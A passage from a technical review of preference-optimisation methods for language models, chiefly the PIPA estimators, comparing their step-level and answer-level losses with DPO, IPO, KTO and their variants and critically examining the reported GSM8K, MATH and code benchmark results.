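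Suppose all solutions to the pens problem begin "Twelve pens make four packs. Four packs cost £", and that 60% continue with "8" and 40% with "6", in both the data and the reference model. The words "Four packs cost £" have the label 1 in 60% of the examples. PIPA-M fits this with g = 0.6 and leaves f equal to the reference. The number "8" always has the label 1, so f must be 1 there, since 1 × 0.6/0.6 = 1. Training therefore changes only the probabilities of the numbers, where the solutions diverge.

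Answer-level labels give the same f in this example, and g differs only during the first sentence, where it is 0.6 instead of 1. With enough data, answer-level labels are therefore sufficient to find the wrong token, and step labels mainly reduce noise. In the earlier example of three wrong solutions and one right one that share a first step, PIPA-N with answer-level labels pushes the shared tokens up once and down three times. These pushes cancel only after g has fallen to 0.25, when the upward push is 0.75 and each downward push is 0.25. If the shared step is instead labelled 1 in all four solutions, its tokens are never pushed down.

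Step labels can also change what the model learns. Multiplying the fₜ for answer-level labels gives the distribution of accepted answers. With step labels, each fₜ depends only on whether the current step is good, so the result depends on how the labels define "good". Suppose half of all solutions to a problem use algebra and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half list cases and succeed 30% of the time. Both opening steps are valid. PIPA-M would learn to open with these probabilities:

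| Labels | Algebra | Listing cases |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-level | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Step-level, from a judge of validity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step-level, from search values with the rule in *PIPA* | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The algebra step has a value of 0.8, so it is labelled 1 even in failed solutions. The listing step has a value of −0.4 and is labelled 1 only in the 30% of solutions that succeed. Search values retain the information that algebra works better, which a judge's labels would discard.

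### Labels that depend on one another

Wang and colleagues justify the independence assumption by saying that the text up to a token determines its label, but the pens example contradicts this. The words "Four packs cost £" are labelled 1 in solution A and 0 in solution B, although the text up to that point is identical. All the tokens in the step share one label, which depends on the number that follows these words.

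When every token has a copy of one answer-level label, the labels are perfectly correlated. If the chance of acceptance is 0.6 throughout an answer of 100 tokens, the probability that all the labels are 1 is 0.6. Multiplying the token probabilities as if the labels were independent gives 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²². The token-level loss is therefore not the negative log-likelihood of the labels, although the whole-answer loss is.

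It is still a sensible objective. Each term is a conditional log-likelihood of one label given the text so far, and statisticians call a sum of such terms a composite likelihood. With enough data and a flexible model, maximising it gives the correct chance of acceptance at every token. But training counts one judgement many times. In Algorithm 1 as written, a 400-token answer has four times as many terms in the loss as a 100-token answer, though graders judged each answer once.

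The loss also allows inconsistent estimates of the chance of acceptance. Fₜ is this chance after token t, and gₜ₊₁ is the chance before token t+1. No text comes between these two points, so with an answer-level label the two values should be equal. Suppose g is 0.5 before the number in "£8", the reference probability of "8" is 0.5 and f is 0.8. PIPA-M then gives F = 0.8, so g should be 0.8 before the full stop that follows. But the second head computes that g separately, and the loss doesn't prevent it from being 0.6.

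Enforcing the equality in PIPA-M would make each g equal to the previous one multiplied by f/ref. After the last token, this gives

F = g₁ · (f₁/ref₁) · (f₂/ref₂) · … = g₁ · f(y)/ref(y)

which is the whole-answer formula. The same thing happens to the odds in PIPA-N. Token-level PIPA with this restriction would therefore be whole-answer PIPA applied to every partial answer, with only the initial share g₁ left to learn.

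The benefit of a separate g at every token is that g can fall close to zero after "£6", so PIPA-N hardly pushes down the rest of the solution, whereas the whole-answer loss pushes down every token equally. But it also increases the risk that g fits the labels without using f, because beyond the first few words almost every partial answer in a dataset belongs to a single solution. The second head's modest likelihoods suggest this had not happened early in training.

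The gap between Fₜ and gₜ₊₁ could serve as a test of the prior constraint. If the constraint is true, a perfectly trained model has no gap. If PIPA-M uses the SFT model as its reference, a gap can remain even with perfect training, because gₜ₊₁ averages over the next tokens the SFT model would write rather than those in the data. Incomplete training would also leave a gap, so a gap alone would not show that the constraint is false. With step-level labels, the test applies only within a step, since the next step has its own label.

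### Comparing steps and sentences in pairs

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, keep the DPO formula and change the data. Their loss compares a correct next step s⁺ with an incorrect one s⁻, after the same correct beginning:

−log σ(β log[m(s⁺)/ref(s⁺)] − β log[m(s⁻)/ref(s⁻)])

All the probabilities here are conditional on the problem and the earlier steps. The objective is DPO with a longer prompt and a shorter answer, so it is also a conditional likelihood, and its result depends on β in the same way.

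To build the pairs, Lai and colleagues had the model solve problems step by step and kept the solutions with wrong final answers. GPT-4 or a person then found the first error in each. The model generated several continuations from the last correct step, and the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer became s⁺. Since a continuation may reach the right answer despite a mistake, GPT-4 or a person could also filter out bad replacement steps. The final dataset contained about 10,000 pairs.

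They compared the method with DPO using 5,000 pairs. Accuracy on MATH was:

| Model | SFT | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

Out of 5,000 questions, the smaller model answered 40 more correctly with Step-DPO than with DPO, and the larger model answered 80 more. The difference of 40 could easily be due to chance, but the difference of 80 is more convincing. With all 10,000 pairs, the 72B model reached 64.7%. Gains on GSM8K were smaller, ranging from 0 to 1.1 points across the SFT models.

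The loss uses only the first wrong step. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) instead trains on every step and weights each one using rewards from a separate model. Ignoring later steps is reasonable when everything after an error builds on it, but a factual answer may contain a false sentence followed by several true ones.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, address that case. They had Llama 3.1 8B write several answers to each factual question and used an automatic annotator to mark each sentence true or false. The answer with the highest share of true sentences became the accepted one, and the answer with the lowest share became the rejected one. The loss is

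−log σ(β · U − β · V)

where U is the total log-ratio of the true sentences in the accepted answer and V is the total log-ratio of the false sentences in the rejected answer. The other sentences don't contribute.

Unlike Step-DPO, this formula does not give a likelihood for which answer is accepted. The probabilities of the two possible outcomes should add up to 1, but here they may not, because the choice of sentences depends on which answer is accepted. For example, if the true sentences in each answer have a total log-ratio of 1 and the false ones −1, then with β = 1 the formula gives σ(2) = 0.88 whichever answer is accepted, so the two probabilities add up to 1.76.

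The results are nevertheless good. The test set had 177 questions on topics absent from training, and Gu and colleagues measured the share of true content in two ways:

| Training | Annotator used for training | FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

FactScore is the fairer measure because it was not used in training. By either measure, ignoring the misleading sentences accounts for about a third of the total gain. On a separate biography-writing test, FactScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, partly because the model wrote less. The average number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, and the average number of incorrect ones fell from 31.6 to 15.2.

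Both teams found that a model's own answers made better training data. In *Step-DPO*, using GPT-4's corrections as the accepted steps reduced the MATH score slightly, from 55.8% to 55.1%. The effect was large in *Mask-DPO*, where training on another model's answers gave 59.4% instead of 77.5%. When Llama could consult a reference document while writing the accepted answers, but not the rejected ones, the score fell to 39.4%, below its level before training.

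### Adding a step term to KTO

*Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds a second term to the KTO loss. This term applies the same formula to each step, with the step's own log-ratio, label and reference point. Like KTO, Step-KTO omits the logarithm, so it is not maximum likelihood.

The step labels came from Llama 3.1 70B, which judged each step with the help of a reference solution. In each round, the model being trained wrote eight solutions to every problem, and Lin and colleagues labelled these and trained on them. After three rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

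| | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Correct solutions with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 53.4% | 35.0% | 3.3% | 27.3% |
| KTO | 60.6% | 35.0% | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| Step-KTO | 63.2% | 47.5% | 16.7% | 19.9% |

The tests are competition problems, and the first three columns give the share with a correct final answer. Step-KTO leads by 13 questions out of 500 on MATH-500 and by five out of 40 on AMC 2023, though after one round it was four questions behind KTO on AMC 2023. It also led on MATH-500 for two 70-billion-parameter models, by three and five questions. The results fairly consistently favour Step-KTO, but no single difference is large enough to be conclusive.

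The last column is more relevant to the purpose of step labels, but less encouraging. Most of the fall in flawed reasoning also occurred with KTO, which received no step labels. The remaining difference in percentages comes almost entirely from Step-KTO having more correct solutions. About 63 of its correct solutions contained a flawed step, compared with about 64 for KTO.

The labelling rule in *PIPA* treats every step of a correct solution as correct. But the language model that Lin and colleagues used to find errors flagged at least one in more than a quarter of the correct solutions that the 8B model produced before training.

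### The baselines called Step-DPO and Step-KTO in *PIPA*

Wang and colleagues compare PIPA with their own adaptations of Step-DPO and Step-KTO, which they call by the original names. They adapted the methods because the originals generate new data, and they wanted to compare losses on one fixed dataset. Each of their pairs contains two complete solutions, which may differ from the first word onward.

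Their version of Step-DPO has the same value as the DPO loss on whole solutions, but it stops the gradient through the correct steps of the rejected solution. These steps still count towards the gap between the two log-ratios, though training no longer lowers their probability. Wang and colleagues also tried removing the steps altogether, as Mask-DPO does, and found that it worked less well. They suggest this is because the size of the gap then depends on how many steps remain.

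The paper describes its loss as equivalent to the original Step-DPO when two solutions share a beginning and then diverge. In that case, the two losses have the same value but different gradients. In the original, the shared beginning has no effect. In the adaptation, the stopped gradient keeps the rejected solution from cancelling the accepted solution's effect on the shared steps, so training also makes those steps more likely, much as SFT would.

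For Step-KTO, they first applied the KTO formula to each step and saw no improvement. The loss they give for this lacks the whole-answer term of Lin and colleagues and uses one reference point throughout. They then settled on ordinary KTO for accepted solutions and, for rejected ones, KTO with gradients stopped through the correct steps. Neither adaptation is maximum likelihood, because the stopped gradients keep the updates from following the slope of the loss.

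### Effects on accepted answers and accuracy

Under the adapted Step-DPO, the log-ratio of accepted answers rose over 200 training steps, without the displacement that occurred under DPO. Wang and colleagues argue that correct steps in wrong solutions resemble those in right solutions, so pushing down the former also lowers the latter. This is plausible, but the unopposed upward push on accepted solutions would also raise their log-ratio.

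Preventing the fall hardly changed accuracy. The DeepSeek-based model answered two more GSM8K questions and one more MATH question correctly when trained with the adaptation than with DPO. Displacement therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to higher maths accuracy in this experiment.

Step labels were more useful to the PIPA estimators. Wang and colleagues trained each of two models with both PIPA-M and PIPA-N, on both paired and unpaired data, which gives eight comparisons of step-level with answer-level labels. On MATH, step labels raised accuracy in all eight, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. On GSM8K, they raised it in three and lowered it in five, with changes from −1.6 to +3.0 points. The MATH result is fairly persuasive because it is consistent, although the eight comparisons share a test set and much of their training data.

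Wang and colleagues conclude that step labels help with difficult problems and may be unnecessary or harmful for easy ones, and note that AlphaMath had found the same. A long solution can contain more correct steps before its first error, so a label based only on the final answer mislabels more of them. That would explain why step labels don't help on GSM8K, but not why they would reduce accuracy. Errors in the search values might explain a reduction, since step labels replace a final-answer check that is nearly always right with an estimate that may be wrong.

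They also varied the threshold for calling a step in a wrong solution correct. An intermediate threshold of 0.5 gave the best accuracy on MATH, and the plotted scores span about two and a half points. At the highest threshold, almost every step in a wrong solution is labelled 0, which is nearly the same as answer-level labelling. At a threshold of 0, a step needs only an even chance of success to count as correct. The best threshold probably depends on how accurate the search values are, so 0.5 may not suit another dataset.

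### Functions as steps in computer programs

Step labels are more reliable for programs, because a computer can run each part separately. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats each function in a program as a step. Its method, STEP-KTODER, uses the *Step-KTO* loss, with one term for the whole program and another averaged over its functions.

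They began with programming problems that had known solutions. A 32-billion-parameter code model rewrote each solution as several functions, and a strong code model wrote tests for each function. The model being trained then received an outline with the function bodies removed and filled it in eight times. To label a function, the researchers inserted it into the reference program, so that mistakes elsewhere could not affect the label. For each problem, they kept at most one program that passed the original tests and at most one that failed. About 83% of the testable functions had at least one valid test, and the training loss omitted the rest.

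The differences in pass rate were small, and clearest on two hard benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | STEP-KTODER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, BigCodeBench Hard | 5.4% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, LiveCodeBench | 10.0% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
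| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, BigCodeBench Hard | 10.8% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, LiveCodeBench | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |

Nechnech and colleagues report relative gains for STEP-KTODER over KTO of up to 11.5%, but BigCodeBench Hard has only 148 tasks. On that benchmark, STEP-KTODER solves two more tasks than KTO with the 3B model and one more with each of the others. They repeated training with three random seeds, and STEP-KTODER beat KTO on both benchmarks each time, which makes a small real effect more likely.

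The evidence that the labels identify the actual faults is much stronger. In failing programs that contained both functions labelled good and functions labelled bad, replacing the bad ones with reference versions repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled good repaired 1.2%.

They also replaced the test results with the judgements of a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, and performance fell. The judge agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones. If its errors are random and the weights are equal, a passing function receives an upward push 52.2% of the time and a downward push 47.8% of the time, so the net upward push is about 4% of what it would be with correct labels. Failing functions still receive 88% of their downward push. Training on such labels therefore teaches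 the model what to avoid but almost nothing about what to keep. The judges in *Step-DPO* and *Step-KTO* worked on maths and may have been more accurate, but an overall agreement rate, which was 73.2% here, would not reveal this kind of bias.

In 1,397 of the 11,440 training examples for the 3B model, the program passed all the original tests even though one of its functions failed its own tests. When Nechnech and colleagues left these conflicting labels out of the loss, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell back to KTO's 11.5%, and the score on LiveCodeBench fell to 11.9%. They argue that the conflicts are valuable because a label for the whole program can never lower the probability of one faulty part of a program that works. *PIPA* gives every step of a correct solution the label 1, so such conflicts cannot occur. The drop on BigCodeBench Hard amounts to only two tasks, which justifies testing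 *PIPA*'s rule on maths but not yet abandoning it.

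## The GSM8K and MATH comparison of DPO, KTO and PIPA

The main evidence that PIPA trains better models than DPO and KTO comes from one experiment on maths problems. PIPA-M scored higher than every baseline in all 16 comparisons, and PIPA-N did so in 14. However, Wang and colleagues do not report how the models scored before preference training, so the results do not show whether PIPA improved the models or the other methods made them worse.

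### Models, data and training

Wang and colleagues used two models with 7 billion parameters, DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. DeepSeek and Alibaba had already trained these models to solve maths problems.

The training data came from the tree search in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*. That search started from about 15,000 training problems in GSM8K and MATH, with their final answers but no worked solutions. DeepSeekMath-Base, which DeepSeek used to make the Instruct version, wrote the solutions in a mixture of text and Python code. The search ran for three rounds, with further training after each. In each round, the researchers kept at most four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem, which gave 57,000 to 59,000 correct solutions per round.

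The dataset has more incorrect solutions than correct ones. For the paired settings, Wang and colleagues matched each correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem and discarded the rest. For the unpaired settings, they used all the solutions. They tested each version with answer-level and with step-level labels, which makes four settings.

Training went as follows:

1. Fine-tune each model on the correct solutions for three epochs (passes over the data).
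2. Freeze a copy of the result as the reference model.
3. Train for one more epoch with DPO, KTO, PIPA or another method.
4. Test the model on GSM8K and MATH.

All training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For each method, Wang and colleagues tried learning rates of 5×10⁻⁷, 5×10⁻⁶ and 5×10⁻⁵ and reported the best result.

### The results

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, as Wang and colleagues report them. Step-DPO and Step-KTO are their own adaptations of those methods.

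| Data and labels | Method | GSM8K, DeepSeek | MATH, DeepSeek | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, answer-level | DPO | 68.39 | 46.94 | 67.17 | 47.78 |
| | IPO | 69.14 | 46.94 | 72.33 | 49.96 |
| | KTO | 76.72 | 47.38 | 62.47 | 46.53 |
| | PIPA-M | 79.08 | 50.82 | 73.77 | 51.60 |
| | PIPA-N | 80.29 | 52.32 | 70.89 | 47.26 |
| Paired, step-level | Step-DPO | 68.54 | 46.96 | 66.11 | 48.38 |
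| | Step-KTO | 75.44 | 47.38 | 62.47 | 45.64 |
| | PIPA-M | 79.15 | 51.94 | 74.91 | 53.26 |
| | PIPA-N | 78.70 | 52.54 | 73.84 | 49.06 |
| Unpaired, answer-level | KTO | 76.04 | 46.72 | 64.44 | 47.08 |
| | PIPA-M | 79.08 | 51.04 | 74.75 | 52.78 |
| | PIPA-N | 80.97 | 52.22 | 74.22 | 52.00 |
| Unpaired, step-level | Step-KTO | 76.81 | 46.98 | 64.14 | 45.64 |
| | PIPA-M | 78.24 | 51.82 | 74.22 | 53.10 |
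| | PIPA-N | 79.98 | 52.78 | 72.86 | 52.52 |

Subtracting the best baseline in the same setting and column gives PIPA's lead in percentage points:

| Data and labels | Method | GSM8K, DeepSeek | MATH, DeepSeek | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, answer-level | PIPA-M | +2.36 | +3.44 | +1.44 | +1.64 |
| | PIPA-N | +3.57 | +4.94 | −1.44 | −2.70 |
| Paired, step-level | PIPA-M | +3.71 | +4.56 | +8.80 | +4.88 |
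| | PIPA-N | +3.26 | +5.16 | +7.73 | +0.68 |
| Unpaired, answer-level | PIPA-M | +3.04 | +4.32 | +10.31 | +5.70 |
| | PIPA-N | +4.93 | +5.50 | +9.78 | +4.92 |
| Unpaired, step-level | PIPA-M | +1.43 | +4.84 | +10.08 | +7.46 |
| | PIPA-N | +3.17 | +5.80 | +8.72 | +6.88 |

PIPA-M leads by 1.4 to 10.3 points, and by 4.9 on average. PIPA-N ranges from 2.7 points behind to 9.8 ahead, and is 4.4 ahead on average.

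The abstract of *PIPA* claims that both algorithms improve performance by 3 to 10% "across all configurations", and Wang and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that both outperform existing methods. The table supports a weaker claim. The better of the two algorithms in each comparison leads by 3.2 to 10.3 points in 14 of the 16 comparisons. In the other two, which use Qwen on paired data with answer-level labels, it leads by 1.4 and 1.6 points, and PIPA-N scores lower than IPO in both.

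### IPO and the largest gains

IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared distance between the gap in log-ratios and a fixed target, so training stops widening the gap once it reaches the target. Its objective rewards answers that people prefer to those of a reference model and penalises moving too far from that model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) notes that this objective does not require the Bradley–Terry assumption.

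*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents IPO as a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit when one answer always wins. This applies to maths, where a checker always ranks a correct solution above a wrong one. On Qwen, IPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH. On DeepSeek, IPO produced ten more correct answers than DPO on GSM8K and the same number on MATH.

PIPA's largest leads all come from settings without IPO. On GSM8K with Qwen, PIPA-M leads by 8.8 to 10.3 points in the three settings where the baselines are versions of DPO and KTO, but by only 1.4 where IPO is included. IPO needs pairs, so it can't use the unpaired data directly. But someone with this dataset could build the pairs, as Wang and colleagues did, and then train with IPO. For that person, a better comparison sets the best PIPA score in each column against the best baseline score anywhere in the column:

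| | Best baseline | Best PIPA | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeek | 76.81 (Step-KTO) | 80.97 (PIPA-N) | 4.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 72.33 (IPO) | 74.91 (PIPA-M) | 2.6 |
| MATH, DeepSeek | 47.38 (KTO and Step-KTO) | 52.78 (PIPA-N) | 5.4 |
| MATH, Qwen | 49.96 (IPO) | 53.26 (PIPA-M) | 3.3 |

By this measure PIPA still wins everywhere, but by 2.6 to 5.4 points instead of up to 10.

### How much could be chance

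If we treat two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.6 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH, which has more questions. Eleven of PIPA-M's 16 leads are more than twice the standard error for their benchmark. The other five are three of the four DeepSeek leads on GSM8K and both Qwen leads over IPO.

This calculation accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test. Retraining with the data in a different order would also change the score, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The 16 comparisons also share two SFT models and two tests, so they are much weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments. Even so, PIPA-M's consistent lead would be hard to explain if it were no better than the baselines under these training settings.

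Some scores in the table repeat. On paired data, KTO and Step-KTO have the same Qwen score on GSM8K and the same DeepSeek score on MATH. Step-KTO has the same Qwen score on MATH with paired and unpaired data, and DPO ties with IPO on MATH with DeepSeek. Some PIPA scores also repeat. For example, 79.08 appears twice. Each column has 15 scores, many of them close together, so a few ties are likely by chance and don't prove a copying error.

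KTO's 46.53% on MATH looks like an error. Each of the 5,000 questions is worth 0.02 percentage points, so the second decimal place of a score must be even. This doesn't affect the leads above, because IPO was the best baseline in that comparison.

The scoring software is another source of error, though a smaller one than usual. Wang and colleagues used the *MARIO Eval* toolkit (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024), which is built to recognise equivalent answers, such as 4.5 and 9/2. Without help from a language model, its verdicts matched human judgement on 97.2% of MATH answers, compared with between 86% and 93% for three other scoring programs. An error rate of 2.8% would still affect about 140 answers, more than the 82 questions that separate PIPA-M from IPO on MATH, but most such errors should affect all the methods alike and so largely cancel out.

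### Learning rates and beta

Searching over learning rates was a sensible precaution, but Wang and colleagues mention no separate validation questions. If they chose the rates by test score, every method's result, including the baselines', is slightly too high.

More seriously, every chosen learning rate lies at one end of the range searched. The DPO methods and IPO did best at the lowest rate for both models. KTO and PIPA did best at the highest rate for DeepSeek and the lowest for Qwen. A better rate may lie outside the range, so it isn't certain that any of the methods had its best learning rate.

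The differences in learning rate also make it difficult to compare DPO with KTO, and their ranking was not consistent across the two models. On GSM8K with DeepSeek, KTO's learning rate was 100 times DPO's, and KTO scored 8.3 points higher. With Qwen, the rates were the same, and KTO scored 4.7 points lower.

KTO is the best-matched baseline for PIPA because both used the same data, batch size and learning rates. Both PIPA estimators beat KTO or Step-KTO in all 16 comparisons. But KTO had a β of 0.1, which Wang and colleagues did not vary, while PIPA has no β and so behaves like a method with β = 1. The value of β affects how soon training stops changing an answer's probability. If the intercept gives even odds, the log-ratio must move by 22 for a classifier with β = 0.1 to predict the correct label with probability 0.9, but only by 2.2 with β = 1. Some of PIPA's advantage could therefore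 come from stopping earlier, which KTO could also do with a larger β.

PIPA also differs from KTO in that it uses the logarithm of the label's probability, applies its formula to every token and learns the share of accepted answers. Separating these effects would require introducing the changes one at a time. *PIPA* comes closest to this with a version of PIPA-M that fixes the share at one half. On unpaired data with step-level labels, this version scored 3.3 points below Step-KTO on GSM8K and 0.9 points above it on MATH. So without a learned share, the logarithm and the token-level formula don't give PIPA-M a consistent advantage over KTO.

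### PIPA-M against PIPA-N

The comparison between PIPA-M and PIPA-N is cleaner because only the prior constraint differs. PIPA-N scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons with DeepSeek, while PIPA-M scored higher in all eight with Qwen. Most of the differences are below two points, but with Qwen on paired data, PIPA-M beat PIPA-N by more than four points on MATH.

Wang and colleagues suggest that PIPA-N may be better when a model learns from its own solutions, and PIPA-M when the solutions come from a different model. This fits the results, because a relative of the DeepSeek model wrote the solutions. But there was only one model for each situation, and the learning rate was 100 times as high for DeepSeek as for Qwen, which could equally explain why the order of the two estimators changed. Training Qwen on its own solutions would test the suggestion directly. Wang and colleagues sensibly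 recommend trying both estimators.

The theory doesn't clearly predict the result either. Neither constraint is true when the SFT model is the reference, and training more suitable references didn't help.

Having more rejected answers seems to matter most for PIPA-N with Qwen. With answer-level labels, its MATH score was 4.7 points higher on the unpaired data than on the pairs. KTO's scores changed by less than a point on three of the four tests and rose by two points on the fourth. PIPA-N's larger gain might be because it treats rejected answers as samples from the reference model, but that doesn't explain why its MATH score with DeepSeek was 0.1 points lower on the unpaired data.

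### Adding an SFT term

When Wang and colleagues added an SFT term to the loss function, KTO's scores rose slightly and PIPA-M's fell slightly. Even the largest change, KTO's gain of 62 questions on MATH, could be chance. The comparison also seems to mix settings, because the KTO scores are for unpaired data but PIPA-M's MATH score of 50.82% without the SFT term is for paired data. If PIPA-M was trained on unpaired data when the term was added, the matching score without the term is 51.04%, and the drop is 46 questions instead of 35.

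Even with the SFT term, KTO scored about three points below PIPA-M on both benchmarks, so the lack of that term doesn't fully explain KTO's lower scores. Wang and colleagues did not try adding the term to DPO. That experiment would have been more useful, because correct solutions became less likely during their DPO training, and an SFT term makes them more likely.

### The missing SFT score

Every method started from the SFT model, but the results don't include that model's score, so they don't show how much each method improved or worsened it. For example, if the Qwen model scored 74% on GSM8K after SFT, PIPA-M left its score almost unchanged, while DPO and KTO made it much worse. If it scored 60%, all of the methods improved it, and PIPA-M did so by about 14 points.

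On DeepSeek, DPO, IPO and Step-DPO may have hardly changed the SFT model. All three used the lowest learning rate, and their scores are within one question of each other on MATH and within ten on GSM8K. If training did hardly change the model, the SFT model would have scored about 68.5% on GSM8K and 47% on MATH, and PIPA would have raised these scores by roughly 10 to 12 points and 4 to 6 points, respectively. This is only a guess, because the same learning rate produced large differences between methods on Qwen.

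*AlphaMath Almost Zero* offers another rough substitute. Its researchers trained DeepSeekMath-Base on the correct solutions from their search, while also training an output layer to predict step values. Without search at test time, the model scored 73.5% on GSM8K and 53.6% on MATH. The MATH score is slightly higher than any DeepSeek score in the PIPA experiment. This suggests that imitating correct solutions can reach this level without a preference loss, although the starting model and test conditions differed.

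PIPA added about five points on MATH by the first estimate and none by the second. One more row in the table would have resolved the disagreement.

### The scores of the original models

DeepSeek and Alibaba published their own scores for the models that Wang and colleagues started from. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) give results both with and without Python, which a model can use for calculations:

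| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, no tools | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, with Python | 83.7 | 57.4 |
| Best DeepSeek score in *PIPA* | 80.97 | 52.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, no tools | 95.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with Python | 94.6 | 85.2 |
| Best Qwen score in *PIPA* | 74.91 | 53.26 |

The best DeepSeek model after PIPA is slightly worse than the original on GSM8K. On MATH, it scores six points higher than the original run without tools, but almost five points lower than the original run with Python. The training solutions include both styles, and Wang and colleagues don't state whether the models could run code during the test, so it is unclear which comparison is right.

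After SFT and PIPA, the best Qwen model scored 20 points lower on GSM8K and 30 points lower on MATH than the original model Alibaba released. It also scored lower than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version before instruction training, which got 91.6% on GSM8K and 55.4% on MATH when given a few worked examples.

The most likely cause is the SFT stage. Alibaba had trained its model with SFT and then reinforcement learning, using a checker and a reward model. Wang and colleagues then trained it for three epochs to imitate solutions by the much weaker *AlphaMath* model. The retrained model's final scores are close to *AlphaMath*'s 73.5% and 53.6%, as expected if the imitation succeeded.

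A problem with the test could also lower the scores. For example, a model that has learned to solve problems by writing Python would do badly if the test didn't run its code. The scoring program is unlikely to explain the whole 30-point gap. Zhang and colleagues found that other programs could misstate accuracy on MATH by more than 10 points, and that their own was the most accurate of those they compared. Running the same test on the released Qwen model would show whether the problem lies in the SFT stage or in the evaluation.

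If SFT caused the drop, the Qwen results compare ways of training a model that has just lost much of its ability. They can still show that one loss function works better than another from that starting point, but not that PIPA can improve a strong maths model. The released model would then have been a better solver without any further training.

Search settings make it even harder to compare scores between papers. Wang and colleagues used a search that follows three solutions at once for GSM8K but only one for MATH, and they don't explain how they chose among the three. *AlphaMath* uses an output layer for step values to choose, and a wider search of this kind raised the model's score from 73.5% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 53.6% to 66.3% on MATH. DPO and KTO models have no such layer. PIPA models have a second head that could be used this way, but Wang and colleagues describe search with it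 as future work, so they probably didn't use it here.

### What the two tests can still measure

Even before *PIPA* appeared, the strongest models had little room left to improve on GSM8K and MATH. *GSM-Plus* (2024) reports that human annotators got 96.8% of a small sample of GSM8K questions right, and that GPT-4 got 93.3%. Later that year, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter maths model scored 95.9% on GSM8K and 85.9% on MATH (88.1% with Python).

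By 2026 neither GSM8K nor MATH was useful for comparing leading models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena, a project that evaluates language models on mathematics, has extended its original benchmark to research mathematics. The two older tests can still show differences between training methods for small models, since scores of 45% to 80% leave room for improvement.

Both tests are closely related to the training data, however, because Wang and colleagues trained on solutions to problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Some of these problems are nearly the same as test problems. For example, the Qwen team found a MATH training problem about the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, and the test set has the same problem with 9 as the divisor. The team removed such problems from its own training data, but Wang and colleagues don't mention doing so.

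All the methods had access to the same problems, so this needn't change their ranking, but it makes the gains less certain to carry over to new questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested models on new versions of GSM8K questions generated from templates. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, scored 53.8% on the original test and 25.6% on the new versions. *AlphaMath* also tested on two sets of problems from outside its training data, one from Chinese university entrance exams and one from university courses. The same tests would have been informative here.

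Wang and colleagues leave tasks other than maths to future work. Chatbot answers would be a very different test, because people disagree about which answers are good and a question can have many good answers.

Wang and colleagues published the conference version in July 2025. No other team appears to have published a replication or used PIPA as a baseline for a newer method, and there seems to be no public code. The scores in the table are therefore the only direct comparison of PIPA with DPO, IPO and KTO.

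## Evidence from other comparisons of paired and unpaired training

The choice between a loss on pairs and a loss on single answers also affects results outside the *PIPA* experiment, but neither consistently does better. Pair losses did better in the most carefully controlled comparison, while KTO beat DPO in training a recent search agent. None of these studies was designed to test a prior constraint. Whether the model trained on answers it had recently written or on a fixed set often mattered more than the loss, and the recent answers usually gave better results.

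### Different losses on the same pairs

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with paired KTO, which scores each answer in a pair separately, and with two losses it introduces. APO-zero is paired KTO with the reference point z₀ fixed at 0, so it has no KL term. APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, but more for the rejected one.

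They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. The test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, averaged over 18 checkpoints:

| Accepted answer | Rejected answer | DPO | Paired KTO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's | Another model's | −0.74 | −2.89 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
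| The model's own | The model's own | +0.56 | −0.51 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
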